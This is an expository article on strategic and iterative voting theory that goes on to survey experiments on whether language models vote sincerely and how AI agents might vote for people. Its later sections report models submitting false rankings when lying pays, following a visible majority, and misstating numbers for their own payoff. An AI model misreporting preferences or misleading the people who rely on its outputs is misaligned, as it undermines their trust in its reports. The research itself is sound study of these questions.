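Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, modeled approval voting by assuming that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, which makes the scores slightly uncertain. As the electorate grows, any trailing candidate becomes far more likely to tie with the expected winner than with anyone else. A strategic voter should therefore approve every candidate she prefers to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the runner-up. Laslier named this strategy in *The Leader Rule* (2009).

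It follows that any equilibrium without ties elects the Condorcet winner. Let X be the winner and Y the runner-up. Every voter approves exactly one of them, so their scores add up to 100% and Y's score is below half. Every other candidate has a lower score than Y. Each losing candidate's score is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to X. Since all these shares are below half, X beats every other candidate head to head.

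Under approval voting, A wins in the divided electorate with 52%, ahead of B with 48% and C with 40%. Suppose voters instead believe that B will win and C will come second. B then gets 60%, A 52% and C 40%, so the voters were wrong about the runner-up. Once they expect A to come second, B drops to 48% and A wins. Under plurality, by contrast, the same initial belief is self-fulfilling and B wins.

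Laslier's assumption of independent errors is demanding, because uncertainty about who will turn out would affect several candidates' scores at once if the same person approves more than one of them. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, allowed for this in large elections with three candidates. They proved that the Condorcet winner still wins in some equilibrium, although other equilibria may elect someone else. When they simulated voters who respond to a series of polls, the Condorcet winner was almost always elected under approval voting but often lost under plurality. The result held when a fixed share of voters always voted sincerely.

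Approval voting does not help when there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever candidate leads the polls, more than half of the voters prefer some rival, and if they follow Laslier's rule, they elect that rival instead.

### Voting in turn with perfect foresight

In a roll-call vote, people vote one after another and hear the earlier votes. If they also know each other's preferences, one can solve the election backwards, starting with the last voter's best reply to every possible sequence of earlier votes. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every voter's plan is optimal at every point the voting could reach. Desmedt and Elkind proved that in such an equilibrium with two candidates, the majority's candidate wins and nobody votes insincerely.

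Their example with three candidates and three voters has a different outcome. A's supporter (A>B>C) votes first, then B's supporter (B>C>A), then C's supporter (C>A>B). Voting has a tiny cost, anyone may abstain, and ties are broken at random. Each voter prefers their second choice for certain to a three-way tie.

Suppose the first two votes are for A and B. C's supporter could force a three-way draw, but she prefers a certain win for A, so she votes for A and A wins. B's supporter likes A least, so if the first vote is for A, he votes for C instead of B. C's supporter also votes for C, and C wins. A's supporter can foresee that a sincere vote would elect C, her last choice. Voting for C would also elect C, and abstaining would lead to a tie between B and C. Her best option is to vote for B, because B's supporter will do the same and B will win.

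Two of the three voters prefer A to B. The last voter sees every other ballot but still gets her least preferred candidate. If we rotate the voting order, whoever votes first still gets their second choice, so any of the three candidates can win, depending on who votes first.

In another of their examples, the Condorcet winner loses. Three voters who rank A>C>B vote first, followed by two who rank B>C>A and then two who rank C>B>A. All seven would rather have an even chance of their first or last choice than be certain of their second. C is the Condorcet winner, but A and B tie. One of A's supporters abstains because three votes for A would lead C's supporters to vote for B and elect B outright. One of B's supporters then votes for A, his last choice, so that C's supporters must vote for B to stop A from winning outright.

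Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Stackelberg Voting Games*, showed that for many common rules and any number of voters from five up, there are preferences for which voters with perfect foresight elect a candidate whom almost all of them rank in one of the bottom two places and who loses all but one head-to-head contest. Yet in their simulations of plurality and veto, more voters on average preferred the winner under perfect foresight to the winner under sincere voting than the reverse. *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) reports a similar contrast for a procedure in which participants take turns eliminating candidates. The worst-case loss of welfare grows with the number of participants, but the average loss is much smaller, and strategic play sometimes raises welfare.

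People are poor at this kind of reasoning, but a program can do it easily when there are few candidates. It needs to consider only how many votes each candidate has so far, not who cast them. With 100 voters and three candidates, that leaves about 4.4 million situations to evaluate. With many candidates, the task may be infeasible. *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (Elkind, 2026) proves that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, if each voter may vote only for candidates in a specified top part of her ranking. The AI model Astra proposed the construction used in the proof. Desmedt and Elkind raised the version without this restriction in 2010, and it is still open.

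### Whether universal strategic skill is harmful

Strategic skill does not always harm the group. In the divided electorate, sincere plurality voting elects C, whom 60% rank last, while all three two-candidate equilibria elect a candidate voters like better. The outcome depends mainly on whether voters can change their ballots together and, if they cannot, on whom they expect the others to support. The order also matters when they vote in turn.

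Shared software could let like-minded voters act together. Bouton and Ogden model elections in which groups of voters, rather than individuals, decide how to vote. In their basic model, where the majority is divided, sincere voting and two-candidate coordination are never both equilibria, and a wide range of preferences produces only one equilibrium. This result weakens as the number of groups with different rankings grows.

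Suppose one program casts the votes of all of A's supporters in the divided electorate, another casts those of all of B's, and C's supporters vote sincerely. C can no longer win in equilibrium, because either program could switch its votes to the other's candidate and defeat C by 60 to 40. But the programs still have to choose between A and B. If both vote for B, A's program cannot gain by returning to A, since that would elect C. The same is true of B's program if both vote for A.

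A fast program that knows every ranking can list the equilibria, but it still has to predict which one the other programs will choose. Copies of a single program could follow a convention, such as voting for the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Under plurality with an odd number of voters, no group could gain by departing from this convention. But the program's designer would have considerable power, because a different convention could elect B. Even a minor default can matter. In the four-voter example, the winner depends on whether voters abstain or vote sincerely when their ballots make no difference.

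Rival programs have less reason to accept a convention that favours A. If B's program can publicly and irrevocably commit its block to B before A's program has acted, A's program has to support B too or let C win. Fast programs might then compete to commit first, and the winner would depend on which program was quicker rather than on which candidate the majority preferred. If programs can still revise their ballots after seeing the current result, an early commitment is worth little because they can withdraw it.

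## Repeated voting in which ballots can be revised

In many everyday votes, people can change their ballots after seeing how others have voted. Participants in a Doodle scheduling poll can change their answers until it closes. Committees hold straw votes before the real one, and opinion polls serve a similar purpose in national elections. Researchers call this iterative voting. In the standard model, everyone casts a ballot and sees the current winner, and then one voter at a time may change their ballot. Voting stops when nobody wants to make another change, so the final ballots form a Nash equilibrium. The web platform *Itero* runs a version in rounds, publishing the scores after each one and stopping when the ballots stop changing or after a maximum number of rounds.

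Voters in this model treat each ballot change as if it were the last. Meir (2017) explains in *Iterative Voting* that voters do not know each other's preferences or who will move next, so they cannot reliably plan ahead.

### When plurality voting settles

*Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) proved that under plurality this process always ends, whatever the starting ballots, if all voters have equal weight, a fixed order of candidates breaks ties, and every change is a best reply. A best reply is a switch to the candidate the voter likes best among those her vote would make the winner. If ties are broken at random, the process still ends when the first ballots are sincere.

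Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, give an example with five voters and alphabetical tie-breaking.

| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > C > D > B |
| 2 | B > A > C > D |
| 3 | C > B > A > D |
| 4 | D > B > A > C |
| 5 | D > C > A > B |

D wins if everyone votes sincerely. One possible run has three moves.

| Move | A | B | C | D | Winner |
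|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | D |
| Voter 1 switches from A to C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | C |
| Voter 4 switches from D to B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Voter 5 switches from D to C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | C |

Voter 1 cannot elect A but prefers C to D, so voter 1 switches to C, and C becomes the winner. Voter 4 ranks C last, so she switches to B. Voter 5 ranks B last and changes their ballot in response. After that, no voter can get a result they prefer by changing only their own ballot.

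When the first ballots are sincere, such a run must end because each switch takes a voter to a candidate she likes less than the one before. Voters switch only to contenders, meaning candidates who are winning or would win with one more vote. Nobody abandons the current winner, because a voter who supports the winner already has her favourite contender. The winning score therefore never falls, and a candidate who drops out of contention gets no new votes and cannot return. In the example, A drops out after the first move and D after the second. Since the set of contenders only shrinks, a voter who switches again must settle for a candidate she likes less. With m candidates she can switch at most m − 1 times, so n voters make at most n(m − 1) moves. The proof for arbitrary starting ballots is longer and gives a looser bound of m²n² moves.

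The theorem does not determine who wins. If voter 2 moves first, she switches to A, who wins immediately. Other orders elect B or D, so any of the four candidates can win. Mousseau and colleagues proved that deciding whether some order elects a given candidate is NP-complete, while deciding whether every order does is easy. Elections this open seem to be rare. Among random elections with three to five candidates and five to fifteen voters in which at least one voter wanted to move, most had only one possible final winner and about a fifth had two.

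### Cycles

If voters don't always choose best replies, voting may never end. In an example from Meir and colleagues' 2010 paper, one voter always votes for A, voter 1 ranks A>B>C, and voter 2 ranks C>B>A. Voters 1 and 2 take turns revising their ballots, starting with voter 2.

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | A, on the tie-break |
| B | B | B |
| C | B | A, on the tie-break |
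| C | C | C |
| B | C | A, on the tie-break |

Every move gives the mover a better result, but the last row repeats the first. This cycle occurs because voter 1 makes A win by moving her vote from the current winner to a losing candidate other than A. If she had voted for A directly, A would have had two votes and the process would have stopped. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues later proved in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) that plurality always settles if voters switch only to a candidate who then wins, even if that candidate is not the best they could elect.

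The 2010 paper also reports that voting can cycle among three voters with different weights, even if they start with sincere ballots and make only best replies. A program that casts a whole bloc's ballots is in effect a weighted voter, so the convergence theorem does not cover an election among three or more such programs.

Most other voting rules lack a comparable guarantee. In 2012, Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein and, in separate work, Reyhaneh Reyhani and Mark Wilson showed that veto converges. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) credits both pairs with showing that no other rule that awards points by position, such as Borda, is guaranteed to converge. Later researchers constructed cycles that start from sincere ballots under instant runoff, Copeland and minimax. These are again worst cases, and Meir and colleagues note that simulated voters almost always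 settle even when convergence has not been proven.

### Voters who act on rough information

In a large electorate, a voter who trusts the exact tally will rarely change their ballot. For example, if the divided electorate from the previous section has 100 voters, sincere ballots give C 40 votes, A 32 and B 28. No single voter can change the result, so the process stops immediately and C wins.

*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* models voters who treat the published totals as approximate. As with the dominating manipulations described earlier, a voter changes her ballot if doing so could help her and cannot hurt her. Suppose everyone thinks each total may be off by up to five votes. A supporter of B then concludes that B cannot win but A might, so she switches to A. Eighteen B supporters switch one after another, until A has 50 votes and the other ten see that their votes no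 longer matter. A, the Condorcet winner, is elected.

The amount of uncertainty matters. If voters allowed for errors of only three votes, A would seem to have no chance, so nobody would change their vote and C would win. If they allowed for errors of ten votes, B would still seem able to win, so B's supporters would stay with B and C would again win.

When voters start sincerely and move one at a time, this process also ends within n(m − 1) moves. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (Meir, 2014) extends the result to any starting ballots, to voters with different degrees of uncertainty, and to groups of voters who move at the same time.

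### Whether revision improves the winner

One way to judge the final winner is by the score that candidate would have received from sincere ballots. Simina Brânzei and her co-authors worked out the worst cases in 2013, and Meir's survey summarises them. Under plurality, the final winner's sincere score is always close to the original winner's, but under Borda it can be arbitrarily far below.

The guarantee for plurality is limited because it counts only first places. Suppose 50 voters rank A>C>D>B, 50 rank B>A>C>D, and one ranks C>B>A>D. A wins the tie-break against B until the last voter switches from C to B, making B the winner. A and B have the same number of sincere first places, but 50 voters rank B last, and all but one of the others rank A second. Under sincere rankings, A has 251 Borda points and B has 152.

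Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, found that letting voters revise their ballots under plurality can greatly reduce welfare in the worst case but raises it on average when voters' rankings are uniformly random. In a 2024 paper, they found that average welfare can rise or fall under other distributions of preferences.

Revision probably helps because it can work like a runoff. When only two candidates are in contention, supporters of the others switch to whichever of the two they prefer, and the one more voters prefer wins. Mousseau and colleagues proved that revision makes plurality more likely to elect the Condorcet winner under two standard models of random preferences, if there are enough voters relative to candidates. But with four or more candidates, a Condorcet winner who leads on sincere ballots may lose after revisions.

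Both effects become small as the electorate grows, because voters usually have no reason to revise their sincere ballots. With three candidates and all possible first-place totals equally likely, sincere ballots are stable in at least 68% of elections with ten voters and 82% with twenty.

### Voters that learn

The voters in these theorems follow a fixed rule and remember nothing. Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017), in *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting*, replaced them with reinforcement learning agents, which learned by trial and error in repeated plurality elections and were rewarded according to who won. Their decisions were about as good as those of well-known voting rules, so agents can get good results from repeated plurality without anyone telling them which replies to make. Liekah (2023), in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, used a similar set-up, with several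 agents learning independently.

More recent experiments with AI voters have mostly not tested how language models would revise their votes in response to a visible tally. The simulated voters of Bürgermeister and colleagues learn over many elections but cannot revise a ballot within one. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), language models playing lawmakers rate draft statements over five rounds, but their positions stay fixed and they do not observe each other directly. When shown a tally, some models may simply vote for whichever option is leading, a tendency discussed in a later section.

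### Programs that can revise thousands of times

Programs could complete the process almost instantly. With 100 voters and five candidates, it takes at most 400 moves if voters start with sincere ballots and every move is a best reply. A server could also collect full rankings and simulate the moves in a fixed order. Meir and colleagues suggested this in 2010 as a new voting rule, Iterative Plurality, and pointed out that voters can still manipulate it by submitting false rankings.

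In the five-voter election, for example, if the server goes through the voters in numerical order, the sincere rankings produce the three-move run above and elect C. But if voter 2 submits A>B>C>D, A starts with two votes and wins the tie with D. No voter then has a useful change to make, so A is elected. Voter 2 prefers A to C, and so benefits from submitting the false ranking.

If programs submit changes directly instead, their speed affects the outcome. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all want to change the sincere outcome, and voter 2 gets A elected if her program responds first. It is established that the order of changes can affect the outcome, but it is an inference that programs would race to exploit this.

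Fast programs may also respond to the same tally at the same time. Suppose C has two fixed votes, voter 1 ranks A>B>C, voter 2 ranks B>A>C, and both start by voting for their favourites. Each sees that one more vote for the other's favourite would tie it with C and let it win the tie-break. Both switch, which leaves the tally unchanged, so they can keep swapping ballots forever. If each instead allowed for an error of one vote in every total, both would stay with their favourites.

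Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, analysed plurality elections in which all voters revise their ballots at once. Each voter assumes that any other ballot may change with a tiny probability, and chooses the vote that is best in the most likely situations where their vote matters. If the first ballots are sincere and the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, one round of revisions is enough for everyone to settle on their preferred candidate of the top two. In the divided electorate, A leads B by exactly four votes, so the condition holds and A beats C by 60 to 40 after one round. With random preferences, the chance that one round is not enough shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

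In one of their exceptions, six voters split evenly between A, B and C, and the supporters of A and B like C almost as much as their favourites. They all move to C, while C's two supporters move to their own second choices. C's supporters then return, giving C all six votes, after which the others go back to A and B and the cycle repeats. Larger electorates can have longer cycles. With 27 voters, the vote totals can repeat every five rounds and the individual ballots every ten. In *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, Kloeckner (2020) found cycles under approval voting too, and proved that such cycles can survive small changes in voters' behaviour.

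A program that plans ahead could also cast a provisional ballot to mislead other voters. In the divided electorate, 20 voters rank C>B>A. Suppose six of them first vote for B, giving B and C 34 votes each and A 32. If everyone else follows Weigel and colleagues' rule, A's supporters then switch to B. The six return to C in the same round, and B beats C by 60 to 40. Sincere first ballots would have elected A, whom the six like least. This tactic is an inference from the model. Weigel and colleagues assume that first ballots are sincere and do not study misleading ones.

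Manipulators can also exploit the rule for ending the vote. In the three-voter cycle, stopping after one, two or three moves elects B, A or C respectively, so whoever controls the closing time can choose the winner. A deadline known in advance favours a program that can submit its change at the last moment. In the five-voter run, B wins if voting closes just after voter 4's move, before voter 5 can reply. Airiau and Endriss's *Iterated Majority Voting* studies a related procedure with a fixed number of rounds, in which a randomly chosen agent makes each proposal, so speed gives no advantage. If voting ends only when nobody wants another change, a single program can block a decision by switching its ballot back and forth.

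These attacks on the ending are also inferences. An organiser could make them harder by closing the vote at a random time or limiting how often each voter may change their ballot. Voters who start sincerely and make best replies one at a time never need more than m − 1 changes each, so a limit of m − 1 would not affect them. It would stop endless switching, but not the six decoys, who each change their ballot only once.

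## Whether language models vote sincerely or strategically

Theories of iterative voting assume that voters respond to the tally by a fixed rule. A language model has no such rule, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it votes. When a model votes sincerely even though a false ballot would have got it a better result, it has chosen to be sincere only if it found that ballot and declined to cast it. It may instead not have known that manipulation was possible, miscounted who would win, or counted correctly but overlooked the false ballot that would have helped.

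### Knowledge of voting theory

*Social Choice Quiz Results* (Peters, 2026) gave ten models 25 multiple-choice questions in a single prompt. Many questions had several correct options, and a model scored on a question only if it got every option right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5. The models did better on the facts most relevant to strategic voting. In nine of eleven runs (one model ran twice), they correctly answered that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies with three candidates and does not apply with two. No model answered that a strategy-proof rule could always elect the Condorcet winner.

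The quiz measures knowledge, which is weak evidence of behaviour. A model may be able to state the theorem and still miscount a Borda election with five voters. Without ever having heard of the theorem, a model could also try every possible ballot and find a false one that gets it a better outcome.

### A benchmark with an exact answer key

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of whether models find and cast false ballots that give them a better result than a sincere ballot would. The model receives a true ranking of the candidates, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot. The rules are plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland, with three to five candidates. A program called the oracle tries every ballot the model could cast, at most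 120, and records which ones improve the result and which give the best result.

The researchers drew rankings at random until they had 20 manipulable elections and 20 non-manipulable ones for each combination of rule and number of candidates, 600 in all. Each election comes with four prompts that differ only in their framing. The sincere prompt asks for a ballot that follows the true preferences. The strategic prompt allows any valid ballot and tells the model to aim for the best possible winner. The civic prompt stresses that honest voting matters, and the expert prompt tells the model that it is a specialist in computational social choice and must find the most effective ballot.

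The benchmark reports separate rates for different kinds of success and failure. The last column gives the score of a voter who picks a valid ballot at random.

| Rate | What it measures | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Share of manipulable elections where the ballot improves the result | 22.0% |
| Optimality | Share of manipulable elections where the ballot gets the best possible result | 20.8% |
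| Near miss | Share of manipulable elections where an insincere ballot brings no improvement | 70.8% |
| False manipulation | Share of the other elections where the ballot is insincere | 92.8% |

The paper reports no results for language models, only the design and baselines such as the random voter's scores. Running four models through every election and prompt would take 9,600 responses. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study reporting these rates for this task and declined to guess them from related work.

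The baselines are still useful for interpreting later results. A random ballot succeeds in 30% of the manipulable instant-runoff elections but only 13% of the Borda ones, so a model that succeeded in 30% of each would do better than a random ballot only in the Borda elections.

The paper's definition of an insincere ballot is a weakness. In its worked example, the model is one of three voters under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking. The other two vote for A and B, and the model's true ranking is C>B>A. If it votes for C, A wins the three-way tie, so it should vote for B. Of the six rankings it could submit, the two that put B first count as successes. But C>A>B counts as a near miss, although under plurality it is the same vote as the sincere C>B>A. Similarly, in approval voting with three candidates, the benchmark treats approving the top two as the only sincere ballot, so a voter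 who approves just her favourite counts as insincere even though that ballot also fits her ranking.

The benchmark also cannot show how a model votes without guidance, because each of the four prompts tells it to follow its preferences, to get the best winner or to care about honesty. It can separate ability from willingness to some extent. If a model finds the false ballot under the strategic prompt but votes sincerely in the same election under the civic one, inability does not explain the sincere vote. The test also asks for only the ballot, in at most 256 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for visible reasoning.

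### Ballot format, list order and persona

Earlier experiments tested whether models vote as people do. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used data from a participatory budgeting experiment in which 180 Zurich students divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects. They gave the same task to 180 simulated voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and another 180 run on LLaMA-2.

Each group voted in four formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and distributing ten points. Kendall's τ measures how closely the resulting project rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The students' rankings agreed closely across formats, with an average τ of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 also often distributed more than its ten points.

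Reversing the order of the project list also changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking, so much that τ fell to −0.2. GPT-4's ranking was more stable when the list was reversed, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. The changes did not reflect a simple preference for whatever came first. Each vote came with convincing reasons, so the instability was visible only in the totals.

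Giving each simulated voter a persona based on one student's survey answers raised the average overlap between GPT-4's choices and the students' from 18% to 30%. But GPT-4 then followed the personas too closely, voting for the persona's district and favourite type of project more often than the students did.

*Generative AI voting*, a study of models standing in for absent citizens, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less consistent with complex preferential ballots than with simple ones. These models are old, and later evidence on ballot format is mixed. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), 77 model voters, one for each community area of Chicago, favoured much the same policies under a ranked ballot and two kinds of approval ballot. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and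 Gill, 2026), four agents with different teaching roles voted on how to respond to a student, and the voting rule frequently changed the winner. Different rules can elect different winners from the same rankings, so this result does not necessarily mean the agents were inconsistent.

Yang and colleagues' models saw no polls and no other ballots, so they had nothing to base a strategy on.

### Voting again after a poll

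A strategic voter who learns from a poll that her favourite has no chance will switch to the contender she likes best. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They simulated electorates of 100 voters, each with a persona and economic circumstances, who chose among seven candidates or parties. Each voter cast a vote and ranked all seven, then saw the totals and voted again. In single-seat elections, the researchers used the second prompt to warn voters that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted, and to tell them that they could vote strategically or sincerely.

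The table shows the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. It equals 2 when two candidates split the vote evenly, and Duverger's law predicts a value of roughly 2 for a single seat.

| Model | Single seat, before and after the poll | Proportional representation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.61 → 1.48 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
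| Qwen3 14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

Onami and colleagues classified nearly all the Qwen and Gemma voters who switched in single-seat elections as strategic. But votes also became more concentrated under proportional representation, where the prompt explained that few votes are wasted. For Qwen and gpt-oss, concentration increased about as much as it did with a single seat. Fear of wasting a vote can hardly explain that increase, so some of these voters were probably just following the leaders.

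Llama is the clearest case, as its voters moved to popular candidates under every system. Their votes in single-seat elections became as concentrated as an 80–20 split between two candidates. The prompt may have encouraged this, because with one seat it listed only the first-round leader as likely to win. A strategic voter would consider the top two, since adding a vote to a candidate who is already winning achieves nothing. If the researchers' count treated only the leader as viable, it would not separate strategic voting from following the crowd.

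The researchers also removed both the warning about wasted votes and the statement about likely winners from the prompt. This made little difference, so the voters were mainly reacting to the vote counts. In another version, the researchers shuffled the counts so that random candidates appeared to lead. For Gemma, this raised the effective number of candidates more than any other change, which suggests that its voters weighed the poll against their own preferences. If they had simply followed the poll, they would have voted for the false leaders.

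These are small models, but larger ones also follow a visible tally. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) had several leading models vote on answers to difficult science questions. Showing them the earlier votes made them more likely to select the answer that had received the first vote. The rate rose from 54% to 68%, and from 40% to 80% for GPT-5. Some models cited the majority to explain their choice. Following the majority can be reasonable on a factual question, because other votes are evidence about the right answer, but in an election over preferences it is neither sincere nor strategic voting.

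Models can also argue for tactical voting. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript from a game in which agents elect a leader over many rounds. One agent tells another that its independent candidacy is weakening their bloc, and urges it to stop splitting the vote and support a third agent. A single transcript doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

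### Assigned preferences and false rankings

Better evidence on whether models lie when it benefits them comes from matching, in which a program assigns applicants to places such as jobs or schools based on submitted rankings. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferences and let them submit any ranking. Five applicants competed for five places, and each knew everyone's preferences.

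Under random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order, so a false ranking can never help. The models ranked truthfully 99–100% of the time. Under deferred acceptance, each place provisionally holds its best applicant so far and replaces them if a better one applies, so truthful ranking is also the best policy for applicants. In the two sets of preferences that the researchers compared with an experiment on people, the models ranked truthfully 95% of the time and the people about 55%.

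Under the Boston mechanism, applicants can gain by misreporting their preferences. Each place accepts applicants who rank it first, and those acceptances are final, so an applicant who ranks an overly popular place first may find her second choice full. The models often submitted false rankings under this mechanism, and often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Their honesty under the other two rules therefore seems to depend on honesty being in their interest.

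The models did not always follow their incentives. Gemini was truthful only about 70–90% of the time under top trading cycles, another rule under which lying never helps. Under a modified version of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lying, the models were truthful 87% of the time, and many of their lies backfired. Describing the places as jobs rather than schools or nurseries had a smaller effect, lowering average truthfulness by about four percentage points. Hoshino and colleagues also noticed that the models named mechanisms and referred to dominant strategies without prompting, so part of their skill may be recall of published theory.

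Under each of the six main voting rules, a voter can sometimes do better by voting insincerely, so a model that behaves as these did would probably cast some false ballots. This is an inference from a related task. In an election, the model would also have to work out which false ballot helps, and the results from the modified version of deferred acceptance show that models can get this wrong.

### What a sincere ballot from a model means

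In the benchmark and the matching experiment, a truthful ranking is one that matches the preferences in the prompt. This definition is exact, and experiments on people use much the same one. But experimenters usually pay human subjects according to their assigned preferences, which gives the subjects a reason to care about the result. A model told that it prefers A to B has no comparable stake. If it does not manipulate, it may be playing an honest voter, or it may not have taken the assigned goal seriously.

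Another question is whether a model's ballot reflects its own preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that models have consistent preferences, which reliably predict the advice they give. But these preferences had mixed effects on how accurately the models answered questions, and no detectable effect on complex tasks. These findings leave open whether a model's preferences would predict its votes.

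Sceptics doubt that language models have preferences that a ballot could sincerely report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with its prompt, and that this breaks the guarantee of truthfulness in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment scheme that makes it best for bidders to state their true values. But if one prompt defines those values throughout, the usual proof of truthfulness still applies. The objection is stronger when a model has no assigned ranking. LLaMA-2's collective choices changed when the same projects appeared in reverse order, so it is hard to identify any ranking that its ballots could have misstated.

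For most purposes, it is useful to call a ballot sincere if it matches the voter's stated preferences. A researcher can ask a model for its ranking and its ballot separately, then repeat both requests with the candidates in different orders. If the ranking stays the same and the ballot departs from it in ways that improve the result by that ranking, the model is voting strategically. If the ranking keeps changing, there is no clear answer to whether the model votes sincerely or strategically.

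### Whether honesty training should carry over to ballots

Developers train models not to deceive people, which might make the models vote sincerely. A ranked ballot resembles a question about the voter's preferences, and a model that ranks its second choice last gives a false answer. That answer may also mislead anyone who later reads the results as a record of what voters wanted.

On the opposing view, a ballot is a move in a procedure rather than a statement. Gibbard's game forms do not specify which action is honest, and someone who votes for their second choice under plurality rule is not asserting that the candidate is their favourite. If a model votes for a principal who wants the best result, it might even fail at its job by casting a sincere ballot that elects the wrong candidate.

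It can be hard to tell whether a model is reporting information or trying to influence a decision. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message to a receiver whose goal was to choose exactly that number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver chose a slightly larger one. In theory, such a sender can credibly convey only a rough interval, because a receiver who took exact numbers at face value would give the sender a reason to exaggerate. The models mostly stated the number that would give them the highest payoff if the receiver chose it. If the true number was 0.50 and the model's payoff was highest at 0.62, the message would be 0.62. This misreports the true number but accurately requests the choice that most benefits the model, and a receiver who knows the difference is 0.12 can subtract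 it.

The models therefore concealed almost nothing, but concealment would not have helped them. If the receiver subtracts the overshoot, a vaguer message makes the receiver's choices less accurate without raising them on average. Some models could be vaguer when asked. When told how many intervals the theory prescribes, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the setting. The experiment therefore does not show whether models stay honest when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The Boston mechanism tests this better, because a truthful ranking there can mean a worse place, and the models often submitted false ones. It is also closer to voting, because the model submits a ranking to a procedure instead of talking to someone. A model's openness in conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of how it votes.

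In matching, a designer can choose a rule under which reporting preferences truthfully is always in a participant's interest. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules this out for ordinary elections with three or more candidates, so anyone who wants sincere ballots from models has to rely on training or instructions. Instructions may not be enough. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, telling models that honesty was important barely changed their messages compared with telling them to maximise their own payoff.

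## AI agents that vote on behalf of people

In the matching experiment, the researchers gave each model its preferences, but an agent that votes for a real person (its principal) has to find out what that person wants. An article by Nokia gives everyday examples, such as personal assistants that learn their owners' commitments and vote on a meeting time, or learn their tastes and vote on a film for the family.

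Augmented democracy, which the physicist César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, is more ambitious. Most citizens now choose every few years between parties that each offer a bundle of policies. If software agents did the reading for them, citizens could vote on each policy separately.

### From a person's views to a ballot

The agent has to learn the principal's preferences, predict her view on a new question, choose a ballot and cast it. An error at any step carries over into the next.

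Learning is difficult because describing yourself takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose agents state positions on a scale and settle on the average. An agent that knows little about its principal falls back on what the model assumes about people in general. If the principal's true position is θ and the general assumption is μ, the agent's position is on average

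λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the principal reveals more.

Suppose Alice's position is 80, Bob's is 30, and the AI model assumes 50 for both. If they took part themselves, they would settle on 55. If Alice reveals enough to put her agent's position halfway between the assumption and her own (λ = ½) and Bob reveals nothing, their agents state 65 and 50, and the result is 57.5. Alice gains from Bob's silence, but their combined loss is higher, because Chen and colleagues measure loss as the sum of squared distances, which is lowest at the average of the true positions. In their theoretical model, people on opposite sides of the general assumption compete by revealing more, while people on the same side tend to leave the effort of revealing information to each other.

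The principal may not know her own preferences either. Larson and Sandholm point out in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that people often have to work out their preferences by gathering and thinking through information. An agent that votes without consulting her may save her that work, but it then has to guess what she would have concluded.

Choosing a strategic ballot requires more knowledge than choosing a sincere one. In the earlier seven-voter plurality election, A and B have three votes each. Suppose the last voter's true ranking is C>A>B, and her agent correctly records C as her favourite but wrongly puts B second. A sincere vote for C would leave A and B tied, and A, her second choice, would win the tie. The agent instead votes strategically for B, which elects the candidate she likes least.

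An agent may cast an invalid ballot, as LLaMA-2 did when it allocated more points than it had. The person it represents will also want proof of how it voted, but a receipt that convinces her would also convince someone who had paid for her vote.

### How accurately agents predict people's choices

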